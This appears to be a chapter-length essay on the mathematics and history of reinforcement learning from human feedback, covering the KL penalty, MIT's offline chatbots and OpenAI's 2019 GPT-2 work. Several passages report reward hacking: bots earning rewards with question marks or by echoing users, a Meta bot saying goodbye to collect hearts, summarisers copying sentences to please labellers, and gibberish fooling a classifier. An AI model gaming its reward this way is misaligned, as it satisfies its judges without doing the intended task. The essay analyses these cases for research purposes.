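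### The objective, one word at a time

The 2019 chatbots used the same objective. With $p_\theta$ for the policy and $p_0$ for the pretrained model, training tries to raise

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\right] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0\right)$$

The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two parts. A larger $c$ shrinks the reward, which keeps the policy closer to the pretrained model. The team set $c$ to 2.

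The divergence is the average of $\log p_\theta(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own replies. The logarithm of a reply's probability is the sum of its words' log-probabilities, so the objective splits into one contribution per word:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \frac{r_t}{c} + \log p_0(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right)\right]$$

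The first term, the reward, usually comes only after the last word, when the user has reacted, whereas the other two terms apply to every word. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, developers of large language models still usually work this way, adding the reward model's score at the end of a response and spreading the KL penalty over its tokens.

The second term penalizes words that are unlikely under the pretrained model. It subtracts 0.7 for a word with a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.001. The third term rewards the policy for varying its choice of words. It adds nothing for a word that the policy was certain to choose and 0.9 for one it chose with a probability of 0.4. Without this term, the best policy would always give the same reply to the same message, and chatbots already tend to repeat a few dull phrases. If the policy is identical to the pretrained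 model, the second and third terms cancel.

The best policy under this objective multiplies each of the pretrained model's probabilities by $e^{r/c}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) explains this form for current language models. Suppose a reply is a single word, the pretrained model has three candidates, and the reward favours question words. With $c = 2$, the best policy is as follows.

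| Word | Pretrained probability | Reward | Best policy's probability | Reward divided by $c$ | $\log p_0$ | $-\log p_\theta$ | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| happy | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.5 | −0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| fine | 0.499 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.0 | −0.7 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| where | 0.001 | 4 | 0.006 | 2.0 | −6.9 | 5.2 | 0.3 |

All three words have the same total, so the policy can't improve by moving probability from one to another. A policy trained only on the reward would say "where" every time. With the penalty, the probability of "where" rises only from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and most of the added probability goes to "happy", which was already a normal thing to say. But a large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty. If the reward for "where" were 20 instead of 4, the best policy would choose it 94 per cent of the time.

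### Learning from conversations that are already over

The MIT team, like the Heidelberg group at eBay, trained on a fixed log, for similar safety reasons. *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a 2020 tutorial, gives the further reason that people find it tedious to talk to a bot early in training, when most of what it writes is nonsense. The tutorial also lists earlier dialogue systems that learned from logs, including one from 2008 for booking flights.

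The team used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each possible next word. If $s$ is the conversation so far, $a$ the next word and $s'$ the conversation after adding it, training moves the estimate $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

The estimate for each word therefore depends on the estimate for the best word that could follow. The factor $\gamma$, here 0.5, reduces the weight of later rewards. After the last word of a reply, $s'$ also includes the user's answer, so the estimates can reflect later turns in the conversation.

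Q-learning can overestimate rewards because it uses the highest estimate among all possible next words. Suppose that all 20,000 words in the bot's vocabulary would lead to a reward of 1, and that the estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will typically be about 1.4. A bot that learns while talking to people would then try the overrated word, get a disappointing reaction and correct the estimate, but a bot that learns from a log can't test the word. The errors are largest for words that rarely or never occur in that position in the log, and each inflated estimate raises the estimates for the words before it.

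Jaques and colleagues used two remedies besides the penalty. The first relies on dropout, which switches off random parts of a neural network. They computed each estimate of future reward five times with different parts switched off, and kept the lowest:

$$Q(s', a') = \min_{i=1,\dots,5} Q(s', a'; d_i)$$

where $d_i$ is the random pattern used in the $i$th run. For a familiar word, the five results might be between 0.9 and 1.1, so the minimum is close to the average. For an unfamiliar one they might range from 0.4 to 1.6, and the minimum is then 0.4. The bot becomes pessimistic about words it knows little about.

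The second remedy replaces the maximum with a soft maximum, which takes all the words into account. In one form it is

$$\log \sum_{a'} p_0(a' \mid s')\, e^{G(s', a')}$$

where $G$ is a word's estimated value before the charge for being unlikely. In the three-word example, the ordinary maximum of these values is 2, from "where". The soft maximum is only 0.3, because the pretrained model gives "where" so little weight. An inflated estimate for an improbable word therefore does much less damage.

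The KL penalty also helps with overestimation. Words to which the pretrained model assigns high probability are more likely to occur in the log, so the penalty steers the bot toward words for which its estimates are based on some data.

### Seven signals with hand-written formulas

Jaques and her colleagues chose their signals from research on what makes conversations enjoyable. The table shows how they computed each one and how much it contributed to the total reward.

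| Signal | Formula | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asking questions | 0.5 for a question word in the bot's reply and 0.5 for a question mark | 16% |
| Laughter | Number of times "ha" occurs in the user's answer | 15% |
| Words typed | Number of words in the user's answer | 15% |
| Sentiment | Weighted score of the emojis that a separate model predicts for the user's answer | 14% |
| Improving sentiment | Whether the user's most positive moment came after the most negative one | 14% |
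| Similarity | Closeness in meaning between the user's message and the bot's reply | 14% |
| Conversation length | Number of turns, with most of the credit going to the last replies | 12% |

The MIT researchers decided for themselves what counted as a good reply, whereas in RLHF people's judgements determine this. No one's judgement of the bots' replies went into these formulas, and the user's reaction only supplied the numbers to put into them. The emoji model had learned from Twitter messages, and the researchers set by hand how positive each of its 64 emojis was.

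Some of the formulas are crude. For example, a simple search for "ha" also matches "what" and "have". The reward for questions doesn't depend on the user, because the bot earns it by writing a question mark and a word like "where". The researchers recognised that a bot could easily exploit this reward, and counted the other signals as "implicit human reward". But a bot can also earn the similarity reward without any reaction from the user, by repeating what the user just wrote.

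### What people thought of the bots

The team first trained more than 40 chatbots on film dialogue and Reddit conversations and put them on a website, where people talked to them for several months. These conversations produced 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a bot's reply. The team then used the pairs to train new bots, starting from a pretrained network with about 95 million weights. One part of the network read each message, another kept track of the conversation and a third wrote the reply.

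Ninety crowd workers then chatted with the new bots for at least three turns each and gave 718 ratings. They scored quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy each from 1 to 7, so the total score can range from 5 to 35.

Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 46,061 pairs in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020). They removed profanity and invalid messages from the log and asked 80 workers to talk to each bot for at least six turns. Website users could vote replies up or down, so to choose the reward signals, the team tested which of 30 candidates scored higher for upvoted replies. They kept eight. Conversation length, which had been part of the 2019 reward, was not among them. Human judgements therefore influenced the choice of signals, but the researchers still wrote the formulas and set the weights.

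The table gives the average totals. The 2020 figures are for a simpler pretrained model, so the two columns are not directly comparable. The third row of Q-learning results is for a rival method in which the pretrained model proposes words and the bot picks the one with the highest estimate.

| Bot | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pretrained model, no reinforcement learning | 18.59 | 16.03 |
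| Plain Q-learning | 11.91 | 8.70 |
| With dropout minimum | 11.07 | 9.38 |
| With words proposed by the pretrained model | 10.58 | 10.17 |
| With KL penalty | 13.98 | 12.18 |
| With KL penalty and soft maximum | 14.67 | 11.30 |

In both experiments, the bots with the penalty did significantly better as a group than the other bots trained by reinforcement learning. The soft maximum helped slightly in 2019 but not in 2020. The 2019 figure for plain Q-learning probably contains a misprint, because its five component ratings add up to 10.92, not 11.91. If the correct total is 10.91, the gain from the penalty was larger than reported, and the dropout minimum helped a little instead of hurting.

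The bots trained with the penalty wrote plausible English and became noticeably polite and cheerful, presumably because users in the log had reacted well to cheerful replies. They still made little sense at times, as when one told a user "i'm sorry, but i'm glad to see what you think".

The first row matters most for judging the method as a whole. The main results table of the 2019 paper leaves out the pretrained model. According to a footnote, the trained bots improved on it in the reactions they elicited but not in the quality ratings. An appendix to the 2020 paper gives the missing score, which shows that the footnote understated the problem. The pretrained model scored 18.59, almost four points more than the best bot trained on the combined signals, and the two confidence intervals do not overlap, so training on users' reactions had made the bot clearly worse in the opinion of the people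 who talked to it.

The 2020 experiment confirmed this. The bots with the penalty drew more laughter and more positive sentiment from users than the pretrained model did, so they had learned to get the reactions they were rewarded for. But users gave the pretrained model higher ratings and more upvotes. The largest difference was in diversity, where the pretrained model scored 4.05 and the better of the two penalised bots in the table scored 2.65. Jaques and colleagues suggest that the bots repeated themselves because they had settled on the few kinds of conversation that earned high rewards in a small log. They conclude that the signals they used as rewards don't fully capture what makes a good conversation.

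### Whether reactions were better than votes

Because the log was fixed, the team could compute any reward from it afterwards and train a separate bot on each one. All of these bots used the penalty, the soft maximum and the dropout minimum.

| Reward | Depends on the user's reaction | 2019 | 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User's sentiment | Yes | 15.40 | 14.40 |
| Asking questions | No | 14.71 | 14.05 |
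| Words typed | Yes | 13.70 | – |
| Improving sentiment | Yes | 13.60 | – |
| Conversation length | Yes | 13.57 | – |
| Users' votes | Yes | 13.00 | 14.53 |
| User's laughter | Yes | 12.98 | 14.28 |
| Similarity in meaning | No | 12.43 | 12.85 |
| Words shared with the user's message | No | – | 14.60 |
| Bot's own sentiment | No | – | 12.05 |
| Avoiding repetition | No | – | 15.48 |

In 2019 sentiment was the best single reward, and votes were among the weaker ones. Jaques and colleagues took this as evidence that implicit signals are a more scalable way to learn from people than explicit ones. They explained that users rarely voted, even though the instructions asked them to, whereas every answer has some sentiment.

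In the 2020 results, votes scored about the same as sentiment, which weakens this conclusion. The 2020 paper nevertheless says that implicit signals outperformed votes. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about ±1.4 to ±2.3 points, so most of the differences in the table could be due to chance. It seems safer to say that sentiment was about as useful as votes, if not more so.

The second column raises a more basic doubt about whether users' reactions contributed much to the result, because rules about the bot's own text did about as well. In 2019, the reward for asking questions, which depends only on the bot's text, did better than every reward based on users' reactions except sentiment. In 2020, the best reward was for avoiding repetition, which doesn't depend on the user either.

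Training on some signals also did not produce the intended result. The bot trained to make users type more did not get the longest answers from new users, and the bot trained on laughter became supportive and cheerful instead of funny. The paper attributes this to the small amount of data. Han and colleagues at Meta, who had far more data, could predict hearts and several other signals well, but they warn that signals are much harder to model when they have little connection to a particular reply or appear only much later, such as whether a user comes back.

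### Learning from users' replies since 2025

Current chatbots have millions of users, who often respond to a poor answer by rephrasing the question or pointing out the mistake. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined such responses in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-chat-1M and WildChat. They labelled 109 conversations by hand and found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative.

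Praise was rare and sometimes misleading. In the LMSYS conversations, much of the praise came from users who had got the model to break its safety rules. A reward for positive sentiment, like MIT's, would encourage the model to break them.

The team then trained two small models to favour replies that users had praised and avoid those they had complained about. They tested the models on WildBench, a set of difficult questions from real users. Vicuna-7B's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 after training on the first collection and to 24.3 after training on the second. Mistral-7B's score barely changed with the first (from −19.0 to −18.8) but rose to 11.7 with the second.

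Liu and colleagues also used the content of the complaints. They had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each criticised reply, either with the user's complaint or from the original question alone, and trained the small models on the results. Including the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on a set of short questions, but lowered them in all four on WildBench, in one case from 51.7 to 31.8. The researchers suggest that WildBench questions already state clearly what the user wants, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes does worse on them.

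Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that needs neither a reward formula nor a reward model. It uses the language model's own ability to understand a complaint. For each token $y_t$ of a reply, it compares two probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, o, y_{<t})}{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

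Here $x$ is the conversation up to the reply, and $o$ is the user's next message. The numerator is the probability the model gives the token when $o$ is included in its input. Suppose a user asks whether water is wet and wants only "yes" or "no", but the model answers "YES, water is wet." The user complains. With the complaint in its input, the model still gives "YES" a high probability, but not the words after it. If the probability of "water" drops from 0.6 to 0.1, $A_t$ is −1.8, and training makes that word less likely in similar cases. The method can therefore identify the words at fault from one ordinary message, which neither a star rating nor a sentiment score can do.

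The team trained four models with four to eight billion weights on 14,000 WildChat conversations. Their win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general chatbot quality, rose by 0.9 to 8.2 percentage points. The model with the largest gain scored slightly lower on difficult mathematics and coding questions, falling from 9.0 to 7.8, while the others stayed level or improved. Unlike the MIT bots, these models mostly did better than the ones they started from, but they were not tested in the kind of live conversation where the MIT bots had fallen short.

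Other researchers still learn a reward first. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, fit reward models to clicks, copying and skipping. They point out that a user who doesn't react to a reply didn't necessarily dislike it, and that some replies are more likely than others to get a reaction. Their method estimates which missing reactions reflect dislike, and they report that it improves RLHF.

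Most of this work still uses fixed logs. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports gains from training on users' conversations and histories. It predicts much larger gains if a deployed model could keep learning from its own conversations, but does not test this.

### Whether the penalty is still needed

RLHF still typically includes a KL penalty because a policy may otherwise exploit errors in the reward model, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes it as a penalty on responses that the starting model was unlikely to produce. In current systems, the starting model has usually already been trained to follow instructions. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) returns to an approach close to MIT's. It estimates the value of each token under a KL penalty, but for models that generate new responses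 during training.

A second reason for the penalty applies even when the reward contains no errors to exploit. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that without the penalty, the objective doesn't refer to the starting model, so the policy may forget abilities that the reward doesn't measure. This happened to the network trained only on music rules. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), on a model for catalyst research, keeps the penalty for both reasons and reports that it makes training more stable.

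These are arguments and descriptions of practice, and none includes a test of removing the penalty. The MIT experiments did test this with human raters, but on small models that learned offline, where the penalty also compensated for unreliable value estimates. A large model that can try out new responses during training needs that protection less.

The KL penalty also does little to prevent exploits that look like normal language. The Meta chatbot that learned to say goodbye to collect hearts was trained with one. "Bye" is a common word at the end of a conversation, so using it more often raises the penalty only slightly, just as adding extra carbon did for the molecule network.

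## How the academic work compares with OpenAI's 2019 method

The Heidelberg translation system of 2018 learned from a reward model, and the MIT chatbots of July 2019 learned with a KL penalty, but neither used both. Two months later, Ziegler and colleagues combined the two techniques to train GPT-2, OpenAI's general language model. They gave it four tasks: continuing a passage from a book cheerfully, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising news articles, and summarising Reddit posts.

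### How the 2019 method works

The team started from the version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, which had learned from web pages. For the two style tasks, they first trained it further on a collection of books in the usual supervised way. The method then has four steps:

1. The language model writes four outputs for the same input, and a paid labeller picks the best one.
2. The team fits a reward model to these choices.
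3. A copy of the language model, now the policy, writes new outputs and learns to score well on the reward model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the original.
4. In some runs, labellers also judge the policy's latest outputs during training, and the team refits the reward model to all the choices collected so far.

Labellers came from the data company Scale AI. With four options, a labeller reads the input once and judges several outputs. If the labeller picks $y_b$ from $y_0$ to $y_3$, the reward model's loss is

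$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

With two options, this loss is the same as the Bradley–Terry loss in the Heidelberg rating study. With four, if one output has a reward of 1 and the others have 0, the predicted chance that labellers pick the first is 48 per cent.

The reward model is also a copy of GPT-2, with a new final layer that produces a single number instead of word probabilities. It starts with what GPT-2 has learned about English and only has to learn what the labellers like. The team tried using one network as both policy and reward model, but couldn't make it work. The policy learned from two million outputs and the reward model from at most 60,000 choices, and the reward model overfitted when the team repeated its data to make up the difference.

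OpenAI's researchers trained the policy with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the token-by-token algorithm that Ahmadian's team later compared with REINFORCE. Plain REINFORCE makes one update from each batch of outputs, while PPO makes several (four in this case) and, like GRPO, uses clipping to limit how far they move a token's probability.

The reward for each output includes the penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

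Here $p_\theta$ is the policy, $p_0$ the original language model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. If the policy is 22,000 times as likely as the original model to write a given text, the logarithm is 10 and the penalty is $10\beta$. For the style tasks, the team adjusted $\beta$ during training to keep the average of this logarithm, the KL divergence, at 10 for cheerfulness and 6 for description. Over a 24-token continuation, a divergence of 10 means each token is on average about 1.5 times as likely under the policy as under the original model. The team fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for news summaries and 0.03 for Reddit summaries.

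The reward also had a small hand-written part. A continuation without a full stop between its 16th and 24th tokens got a fixed score of −1, as did a summary without a line break in the right place.

### Cheerful stories and copied summaries

The style tasks needed only 5,000 choices. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences* (2019), labellers preferred the trained model to the untuned one 88 per cent of the time for cheerfulness and 86 per cent for description. In one passage where three people walk up to a police station counter, the untuned model had someone ask whether he could help them, while the trained model had the constable smile and wave them in with twinkling eyes.

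For summaries, the team collected 60,000 labeller choices for each dataset. Labellers preferred the tuned model's summaries to the untuned model's 96 per cent of the time for Reddit posts and 91 per cent for news. They also preferred them to the human-written reference summaries, by 96 to 4 for Reddit posts and 84 to 16 for news. But copying the first three sentences of the original text beat the tuned model on both datasets, by 55 to 45 and 60 to 40 respectively.

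The model learned to copy, lifting whole sentences from the source 71 per cent of the time on Reddit and 98 per cent on news. Copying made its summaries accurate. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained no false statements, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained on the reference summaries. The labellers' instructions included a penalty for inaccuracy but none for copying.

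In OpenAI's 2019 work, labellers rated copied sentences above the reference summaries, although Ziegler and colleagues considered the references accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They suspected that the labellers worked quickly by checking whether a summary was copied and choosing it if so. The policy's large wins over the references therefore show that it had learned what labellers would choose, but not that it wrote good summaries. Labellers from the same company had supplied the training data and judged the results, which Ziegler and colleagues called "perilous".

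OpenAI's labels were also noisy. Two authors judging the same four outputs picked the same one about 60 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent by chance. Two labellers agreed on 38 per cent of the cheerfulness choices and 46 per cent of the Reddit choices. (The paper's main text gives these two figures for agreement between authors and labellers, but an appendix table puts that agreement at 44 and 38 per cent.) After a simple correction for chance, the labellers' agreement is 0.17 and 0.28, against about 0.5 for the authors. The Heidelberg students' alpha was between 0.23 and 0.28. The measures differ, but OpenAI's labels do not seem to have been more reliable than the students'.

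### The methods part by part

The table compares OpenAI's method with the three closest academic projects: the Heidelberg study of ratings and preferences, the first set of MIT chatbots, and the Darmstadt summarisers by Böhm and colleagues.

| Part of the method | Heidelberg, 2018 | MIT, 2019 | Darmstadt, 2019 | OpenAI, 2019 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy writes free text | Yes | Yes | No, it selects sentences | Yes |
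| Human feedback | Students' ratings and choices | Users' reactions, some votes | Crowd workers' ratings | Paid labellers' choices |
| Learned reward model | Yes | No, hand-written formulas | Yes | Yes |
| Reward learned from preferences | In one of two versions | No | In one version, inferred from ratings | Yes, best of four |
| KL penalty | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| General pretrained language model | No | No | In the reward model only | In the policy and the reward model |
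| New outputs scored during training | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fresh human labels during training | No | No | No | In some runs |
| Amount of feedback | About 16,000 ratings and 7,000 choices | 14,232 pairs of messages and replies | About 12,500 ratings | 5,000 to 60,000 choices per task |
| People judged the trained system | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every part in OpenAI's column except the general pretrained policy had a precedent in research on language. The Cambridge telephone system even collected fresh labels during training in 2016. But no academic project had all the parts, and the Heidelberg and MIT systems each lacked a part that the other had.

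The amounts of feedback are closer than one might expect, but the Heidelberg students judged the same 800 translations repeatedly, while OpenAI's 5,000 choices for a style task covered up to 20,000 different continuations. Judging the same text again gives a reward model no new texts to learn from.

### One objective in two notations

The MIT team and OpenAI wrote their objectives differently. Jaques and colleagues divided the reward by a constant $c$ before subtracting the KL divergence. Averaging OpenAI's reward $R$ over the policy's outputs gives

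$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

Multiplying the MIT objective by $c$ turns it into OpenAI's with $\beta = c$. A positive constant factor doesn't change which policy is best, so the two objectives have the same solution when the reward and starting model are the same. For example, suppose an output has a reward of 3 and a log-ratio of 1. With $c = \beta = 2$, it contributes 3/2 − 1 = 0.5 to the MIT objective and 3 − 2 = 1 to OpenAI's. Every other output's contribution also doubles.

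The MIT team set $c$ to 2, while OpenAI's fixed values of $\beta$ were 0.1 and 0.03. The rewards were on different scales, so MIT's penalty was not necessarily stronger. OpenAI rescaled its reward model so that rewards for the original model's outputs had an average of 0 and a variance of 1, whereas MIT's reward was a weighted sum of laughs, question marks and other signals.

The two teams also weighted later rewards differently. MIT halved the weight of a reward with each further step, so a penalty four words ahead had only a sixteenth of its full weight. OpenAI gave every token in the output full weight. The two objectives are the same as written, but MIT's training optimized a version of its objective that favored near-term rewards.

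A larger difference is the text each policy could learn from. Most of MIT's signals came from what a user typed next, so the team could not score a reply that no user had seen, and the bots had to learn from a fixed log. OpenAI's reward model could score any text, so the policy could write two million new outputs per run and learn from each one. Because the policy learned from new outputs, the penalty mainly had to guard against errors in the reward model.

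Ziegler and colleagues asked labellers to judge only how cheerful or descriptive a continuation was, and relied on the penalty for departing from GPT-2 to keep it coherent and on topic. Labellers only had to indicate what they wanted changed, because GPT-2 could already write fairly normal prose. This helps explain how 5,000 choices could be enough.

### Which differences mattered

OpenAI tested the penalty by removing it, with a reward that came from a classifier trained to recognise positive Amazon reviews, not from people. Without the penalty, the policy wrote strings of words like "easily easily easily", to which the classifier gave a 99.97 per cent chance of being positive. The team then added a bonus for varied output, which corresponds to keeping the $-\log p_\theta$ part of the penalty and dropping the $\log p_0$ part. The policy still wrote gibberish, though it was more varied, so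 it needed the comparison with the original model.

A year later, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) tested the strength of the penalty with a reward model trained on people's choices, using summarisers that ranged from close to the starting model to far from it. Labellers liked the summaries better after a little training against the reward model, but further training made the summaries worse even though the reward model predicted that they would improve. Eventually its scores were negatively correlated with the labellers' preferences. A penalty might also have limited the damage in the eBay experiment, but it could not have made the customers' star ratings informative.

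A bug at OpenAI showed that the penalty can't prevent bad output that reads like normal language. The bug reversed the sign of the reward, but the penalty still kept the output close to natural language. Labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only fluent, sexually explicit text.

The other differences are harder to judge. The table shows how often labellers preferred the first-named version in OpenAI's direct comparisons.

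| Comparison | Cheerful | Descriptive | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human choices against the Amazon classifier | 77% | – | – | – |
| Fresh labels against fixed labels | 50% | 52% | 64% | 65% |
| 20,000 choices against 5,000 | 52% | 53% | – | – |
| 60,000 choices against 30,000 | – | – | 40% | 62% |
| 60,000 choices against 15,000 | – | – | 79% | 47% |

Collecting fresh labels made no difference to style but seems to have helped with summaries. For Reddit, the paper's introduction gives a figure of 71 per cent, but the results table gives 64. The lower figure is also uncertain, because the Reddit model trained on 60,000 choices lost 60–40 to the one trained on 30,000. Doubling the data shouldn't make a model worse, so chance differences between training runs can probably shift a result by ten points or more. An advantage of about 15 points on both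 datasets is still suggestive, and the authors also found that the version with fixed labels often wrote inaccurate Reddit summaries.

Fresh labels would matter more for summaries because a summariser's outputs change more during training. Cheerful sentences stay much the same, so a reward model trained only on GPT-2's early attempts can still identify them later. But once a summariser starts to copy from the source text, its outputs look quite unlike the ones that labellers judged at the start.

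Continuous labelling required labels to come back within about half an hour, and OpenAI's team often noticed a drop in label quality only after training had ended. Continuous labelling also affected the choice between ratings and comparisons. In an early version, labellers gave scores from 1 to 10, and their standards drifted as the policy changed. The Heidelberg students judged a fixed set of translations and didn't have this problem, which is another reason the two groups could reasonably choose different formats.

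Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting labels in large batches, with a round of training after each batch, instead of in real time. They noted that the Facebook team behind the film-question bot had reached a similar conclusion in 2016. Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach and gave labellers detailed instructions and regular feedback. Their labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time when choosing between two summaries. RLHF therefore did not need the real-time system used in 2019, though it still involved returning to people for new judgements.

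On OpenAI's style tasks, performance was worse with fewer than 5,000 labels, but adding more beyond that made little difference. The results for summaries are too erratic to show a trend. The number of labels is therefore unlikely to explain why OpenAI's gains were so much larger than Heidelberg's, although the variety of texts judged may be part of the reason.

OpenAI's use of a general pretrained model is the clearest difference from the academic work, but OpenAI did not test how much it mattered. That would have required a run with the same labels and a network without pretraining. Other experiments suggest that pretraining helped the reward model in particular. Heidelberg's reward model, which had no pretraining, needed 90,000 additional examples scored against references, and Darmstadt's worked best with BERT. Stiennon and colleagues later found that doubling the number of comparisons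 made a reward model about 1.1 percentage points more accurate, while doubling its size added 1.8 points. A larger pretrained model could therefore make up for a shortage of labels, which the academic groups could not do with the networks they used.

### What the papers credit to one another

Ziegler and colleagues credit Christiano's 2017 work on games and robots for their way of asking people to choose between outputs, and Jaques's work on music and chatbots for the penalty. They also cite Kreutzer's 2018 rating study, rather than the eBay study, for "off-policy reward learning for translation". So OpenAI's team knew about Heidelberg's reward model, but they don't say they took anything from it.

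Another explanation for the similarity between the two reward models is that the Heidelberg and OpenAI researchers both adapted their loss for pairwise choices from a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues. Kreutzer and colleagues at Heidelberg state that theirs follows that paper. Jaques and colleagues at MIT, by contrast, cite the paper as an example of the button-pressing that they thought would not scale. Two months later, OpenAI reported results from tens of thousands of such choices.

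OpenAI's reference list contains none of the Heidelberg papers from before 2018 and nothing on the Cambridge telephone system. Ziegler's team may not have known of the Cambridge system, since research on telephone systems overlapped little with research on text generation.

The later OpenAI papers are less precise about translation. Stiennon and colleagues say they follow Ziegler's and Böhm's teams, and they credit the penalty to the MIT chatbot research. They cite the eBay paper and a 2016 paper by Bahdanau and colleagues for human feedback in translation. But Bahdanau's team used simulated rewards, as Kreutzer and colleagues had pointed out, and Stiennon and colleagues cite Bahdanau's paper again a few lines later as an example of training on BLEU.

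Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) repeat both citations in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. They write that researchers originally developed RLHF for simulated robots and Atari games, and that OpenAI and others then applied it to summaries. That work, they add, was "in turn influenced by similar work using human feedback as a reward" in dialogue, translation and other fields.

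This is the most direct acknowledgement of academic influence in the three papers. It is some evidence of that influence, because Jeff Wu and Paul Christiano co-wrote all three. But the penalty is the only part of the method that any of the papers traces to academic work on dialogue or translation. The acknowledgement also lists Bahdanau's paper under human feedback, so it was probably not a careful account of what had influenced whom. The documented influence runs from the 2017 work on games, with the penalty from MIT, to the 2019 language models and then to InstructGPT.

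### Cheap feedback and AI safety

The groups wanted human feedback for different reasons. Kreutzer and colleagues valued ratings because, unlike reference translations, they are "fast and cheap to elicit from non-professionals". They expected the quantity of this feedback to make up for its weakness, so they naturally measured success by how close a system came to one trained on references.

OpenAI wanted "to move safety techniques closer to the general task" of machines talking to people. Its researchers had proposed ways for people to supervise AI systems on questions too hard to judge unaided. In debate, for example, two systems argue opposite sides and a person decides which is right. In amplification, a person works through a hard question with help from AI systems. Both methods need models that communicate in natural language and learn from human judgement, so Ziegler's team saw its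 work on stories and summaries as a step towards them. The team also hoped a learned reward could represent requirements that are hard to express in a formula, such as not lying.

The motives partly overlapped. Ziegler and colleagues also mention tasks where supervised data is scarce or automatic measures capture quality poorly, two problems that had concerned the Heidelberg group for years. The MIT team worried about safety too, but in the narrower sense of preventing a chatbot from picking up offensive behaviour from its users.

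Each group's motives affected what it treated as a result. A translation company would consider a summariser that copies sentences a disappointing product. OpenAI's model did this, and the researchers also saw it as an example of the problem they wanted to study, because the model had satisfied its judges without doing what they intended it to do. They described this openly and blamed the quality of their data.

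OpenAI's approach was also expensive. Stiennon and colleagues needed thousands of hours from labellers, and training their largest policy took the equivalent of one graphics processor running for 320 days. Because of the cost, they did not test whether supervised training would have worked as well if labellers had spent the same time writing good summaries. That comparison would have answered the Heidelberg group's original question, whether judging output is a better use of people's time than producing correct answers.

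### Two readings of the record

Neither group claimed to have invented learning a reward from people. Kreutzer and colleagues credit the idea to Christiano's team and to a 2009 paper by Knox and Stone, and say their own setting differs because they learned from a fixed log instead of interactively. They claimed to have improved translation with real human feedback, after years of work with simulated feedback.

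In the introduction to OpenAI's paper, Ziegler and colleagues write that reward learning had only recently been combined with modern deep learning and had "only been applied to relatively simple simulated environments." The announcement on OpenAI's website makes a similar claim about games and robots. The claim is wrong, as the paper's own survey of earlier work shows. The Heidelberg study had already used deep networks, human ratings and a learned reward on translations of real talks.

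That study had all three steps of RLHF and a policy that wrote free text, so one can argue that academic researchers already had the method and that OpenAI combined known parts with a bigger model. The MIT team had published the KL penalty. OpenAI's use of PPO instead of REINFORCE is a weak claim to novelty, since Ahmadian's team later found that simpler algorithms did at least as well on language models. Cambridge researchers had already collected new labels during training, and doing so made no difference on half of OpenAI's tasks. Ziegler's team describe their contribution as extending earlier reward learning with pretrained models and KL regularisation, and say they got their results by "straightforwardly applying reward learning to language generation".

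The 2019 work was arguably new because its components had not achieved the same things in earlier systems. Heidelberg's reward model learned partly from BLEU scores, so the study cannot show what human judgements alone would have achieved. OpenAI's main summarisers never used a reference summary, and its style models had no correct answers to learn from. The MIT bots had the penalty, but people who talked to them preferred the model they had started from, whereas OpenAI's labellers preferred the trained style models by a wide margin.

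OpenAI's method was also more general. Human feedback can teach a translation system to translate better, but not to summarise. Ziegler's team used one language model and one procedure for all four tasks, and changed little besides the training text, the instructions to labellers and a few settings. Ouyang and colleagues later applied the same approach to whatever customers asked GPT-3 to do, adding a stage of supervised training on answers written by people. Labellers preferred the output of their model, which had 1.3 billion weights, to that of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

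That success came in 2022 and is weak evidence of how well the method worked in 2019, when OpenAI's researchers liked its summaries less than the reference summaries. The style results are better evidence of novelty because they show that a few thousand human choices could redirect a general model while the penalty preserved its fluency, which no earlier language system had demonstrated with human judges.
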